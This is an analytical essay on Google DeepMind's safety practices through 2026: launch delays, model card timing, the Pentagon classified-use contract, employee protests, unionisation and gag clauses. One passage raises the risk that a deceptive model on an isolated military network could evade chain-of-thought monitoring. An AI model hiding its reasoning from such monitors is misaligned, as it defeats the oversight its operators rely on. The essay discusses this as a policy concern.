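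A better example of safety work delaying a launch came two months later. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a product announcement from May 2025, introduced Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google wrote that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and to consult safety experts before a wide release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August. If the tests delayed the launch, safety staff influenced it. But Google had only started testing the mode in May, so it might have needed much of that time anyway, and it did not say who had asked for the extra safety tests.

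### After the letter

Google responded to the letter in statements to reporters. By June 2026, PauseAI UK had posted no direct reply from Hassabis or the company. Google had by then partly met the first demand by widening its framework's release check, but no public evidence links that change to the letter.

Google also started publishing its reports sooner. It launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, gives the same date for the model's card. Google DeepMind published a separate report on the dangerous-capability tests that month, so the public no longer had to wait for an update to a thin first card.

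The law now requires some of this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The EU's AI Act also requires safety documentation, but mainly for regulators.

Google gave some outsiders access to Gemini 4 before the public. According to Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, it offered Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. The model's card is dated 13 days later, 13 October, a gap that matters less when only a few specialist partners have the model than when anyone can use it. Also on 13 October, Anca Dragan and a colleague, Popa, described Google's approach to the model's safety and security in a public post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's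 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, has sections on independent external testing, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The timing for the next model is less clear. Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Carbon as Google's strongest model on 28 October (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Google DeepMind's list of model cards still had no card for Carbon when the newest entry on the list was from 5 November, eight days after the announcement and five days before the wide release.

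## The Pentagon contract of 2026

Google alone had decided how to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in early 2026 it was negotiating with the US Department of Defense, which wanted to use Gemini on classified work for any lawful purpose. Many employees wanted limits on that use, and several of the lab's leaders had publicly promised not to support one kind of weapon that such use might involve.

### The promises and their removal

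The oldest promise dates from Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that, under the acquisition agreement, "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." Outsiders know the clause only from descriptions like this one. Google might argue that the clause doesn't cover Gemini, because the lab that makes it has included the former Google Brain since 2023.

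In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge not to help anyone develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without human control. Hassabis and Legg signed it too, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini.

Google made a wider promise that year, after employees revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against it and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot. Google let the contract lapse and published its AI Principles, in which it ruled out AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people or directly help injure them, and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

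Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. The signatories of the 2018 pledge had not withdrawn it, but Google no longer had a published rule against working on weapons.

### Turner's campaign

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's wording.

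Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July, is the fullest account of what happened inside Google. He first objected to Google's sale of cloud services to US immigration agencies, then turned to the Pentagon talks in February. He thought Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers more easily than one star, so he concentrated on Dean. He also preferred one powerful ally to a group of them, because Google could split a group by offering some members large bonuses to stay.

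Turner wrote a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and about 250 employees signed it within a day or two. In March Dean signed a court brief in which AI experts supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed it, and Turner had recruited eight of them. Dean was the only Google executive who publicly opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

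Turner then wrote a 25-page framework that Google could offer the Pentagon in place of its terms. It prohibited autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would advise on contracts and could delay one by up to ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but they would have to disclose that in a yearly report to all AI staff. The body would have had much less power than the 3-3-3 board DeepMind's founders had wanted, and it could not have stopped a deal.

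He proposed over lunch on 17 March that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months, and he never received an assessment.

On 27 April more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed the contract the same day, and The Information reported it within hours. Turner found out at 11:45 pm from a group chat. He left the company on 9 June.

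Much of this account rests on Turner's word. He withheld the full petition and the details of his lunch with Dean, and nobody else has publicly confirmed how the policy staff handled his framework. News reports support the outline. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that "over 100" people petitioned Dean, which is lower than Turner's figure but compatible with it, and that Google did not tell staff about the signing. The closest thing to an announcement was an internal newsletter note in which Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supported a "consensus" on lawful use without mentioning a deal.

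Turner also says senior managers kept assuring him Google would not accept such terms. Transformer reports the same claim from an unnamed DeepMind researcher, who could be Turner. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at the lab in Britain, provides better support. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that she said the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust leadership, and that "it's all left very broad".

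### What Google agreed to

Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the AI "should not" help with domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without adequate human supervision.

Turner calls these limits non-binding, and the legal experts reporters consulted largely agree. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also accepted that it has no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

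These terms matter most in combination. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. If one of Gemini's filters blocked an agency's request to do this, then on Bullock's reading the government could require Google to remove the filter, and Google could not refuse on the ground that the contract discourages such surveillance.

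Google may not know that it is happening. Turner guesses, plausibly, that the military will run Gemini on servers cut off from Google's own network, since commanders are unlikely to send classified plans to a company.

Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave more protection, because it seemed to include a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock cautioned that other clauses might undo the guarantee.

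### The case for signing

Hassabis and Tom Lue, by then the lab's vice-president of global affairs, had defended military work at a staff meeting in January. Business Insider obtained a recording, and Claw Times relays the main quotations. Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with the company's approach and added, "It's incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments." Lue said the test for any partnership was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks".

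Hassabis has a serious point about democracy. If a company decides which lawful acts an elected government may carry out, a few executives gain a power that voters never gave them and cannot take away. The founders' plans for their own board had raised the same problem.

Google also had commercial and legal reasons to sign. Its rivals had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would have had capable models anyway. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied them. Google had also seen what happened to Anthropic, although a federal judge had since blocked enforcement of the supply-chain label and called it "Orwellian". Google said publicly that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of firms supporting national security.

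None of this explains why the terms had to be so weak. Google could have worked with the government while refusing particular uses, as Anthropic had tried to do. It also signed ten weeks before the Pentagon's deadline, when it still had time to bargain.

Lue's test is hard to apply to this contract. In January he was talking about fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, where Google can usually tell what a government wants to do. Google can still judge whether serving the military does more good than harm overall. But it cannot weigh the benefits and risks of uses it never hears about, and it has given up the right to veto lawful uses.

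Hassabis also said after the 2025 update that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner argues that this cannot be true, because Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the prohibitions. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighs benefits against harms. Even so, the change was large, because a company without a published prohibition has to decide each case during negotiations, when the customer can press it to agree.

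It is less clear whether the signatories of the 2018 pledge have broken it. Turner thinks they have, because they still build AI for a military that wants autonomous weapons and that Google can no longer restrain. The signatories could reply that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run inside something like a drone. He worried more about the precedent the deal set for later systems.

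### Signs that staff had some effect

The court brief seems to have worried the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report of 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered Project Maven, and the Google signatures on the brief added to their fear that the company might back out again. Turner reasonably takes some credit, having recruited Dean and several other signers. But the brief did not make Google less willing to sell, and the company signed about six weeks later. Officials who feared another withdrawal might have pressed harder for terms that gave Google no veto, though no report shows that they did.

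A stronger case predates Turner's campaign against the Pentagon deal. On 11 February Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, a few weeks after submitting a proposal that was among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

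If the review caused the withdrawal, someone at Google can stop a military project on ethical grounds. That would be the clearest example in this history of a project being stopped, and Turner accepts it as a sign that the review sometimes works. Bloomberg did not report who carried out the review or whether safety researchers took part. The ethical problem was also easy to recognise because the contest's purpose was to control drone swarms, whereas a general contract for Gemini gives reviewers no particular weapon to object to.

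Google risked little by leaving a contest that other companies wanted to win, but refusing the classified contract could have exposed it to the treatment Anthropic received.

Turner believes Dean could have stopped the contract by threatening to resign. He infers that Dean made no such threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit. This inference is shaky because, by Turner's own account, the Pentagon would have refused his framework, so Dean could have pushed hard and Google could still have signed without winning any concession. Dean left in August with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner praised him for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information links the departure to the contract.

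Ordinary employees had less leverage than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. In 2024 Google fired more than two dozen employees after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. The unnamed Google DeepMind researcher said that the letter against the Pentagon deal eventually gathered around a thousand signatures, and that many staff had not heard of the contract. Turner knew of only one other person who had resigned over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security.

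### Whether the contract was a safety question

Google's managers could fairly object that the company didn't hire safety researchers to decide military policy. They have no special knowledge of when a country should use force, and Congress and the courts exist to limit what the military may do. Turner's campaign gives this objection some support because it grew out of anger at killings by federal immigration officers, not out of a finding about Gemini.

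The objection is partly right. Whether the United States should have autonomous weapons at all is a political question, and a machine-learning researcher's vote on it should count no more than anyone else's. But relying on Congress is little help in the short run. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that lawmakers were far from passing limits on military AI when Google signed.

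But Google also made technical commitments in the contract. It agreed to change its safety filters on request, and those filters are made by people who study how models fail. The unnamed researcher said that Google had neither trained nor evaluated its general-purpose models for surveillance and weapons. Whether Gemini is reliable enough to help choose targets is a technical question, and safety staff are among the people best placed to answer it.

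Turner raises another technical problem, which is that a deceptive model would be harder to catch on an isolated military network, where it could do great damage. Developers can look for signs of deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, a method Google discusses in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google's staff could not do this on an isolated network, and Turner doubts that the military will have trained people to do it. The Pentagon could train its own monitors, so this is more an argument for putting conditions in the contract than for refusing it.

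The episode is therefore stronger evidence about safety staff's influence over sales than over research or training. No public report shows that Google asked its safety researchers about the filters or the monitoring before it signed. Turner had offered contract language and an oversight process but could not get an answer on either.

### What staff are asking for now

Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that companies cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually laws. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the lab, had said publicly that the deal left him "incredibly ashamed". According to Turner, Kirsch's essay "Trust is not Governance" independently reaches the same conclusion about Hassabis's reliance on personal trust. Kirsch was still working at Google DeepMind when Turner published his account in July, so the essay adds a serving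 researcher's support to the argument, but it does not oblige managers to respond.

Other employees have tried to gain formal bargaining power. On 5 May, staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports 98% support for the bid, but only the union's members at the lab voted, so the figure is weak evidence of support among the rest of the staff.

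Google turned down voluntary recognition on 20 May and offered to meet through ACAS, Britain's public mediation service for workplace disputes. The union presented the offer as the start of recognition talks, and Google called it "a standard next step". According to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), the company described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Recognition on those terms would protect staff who organise but would not oblige Google to negotiate over military customers.

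By November some researchers were asking for the freedom to discuss AI's risks in public. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) describes growing frustration among London employees with legal limits on what they can say. Their contracts included clauses that banned them for life from criticizing the company.

Wilkins also reports Google's reply, which is that it does not enforce the ban against people who have left and now gives new staff a different contract. That is a real concession, but people who signed the older contracts still have to trust the company not to enforce the restriction. In early November the researchers were still asking Google to delete the old clauses, and it would lose little by doing so if it does not intend to use them.
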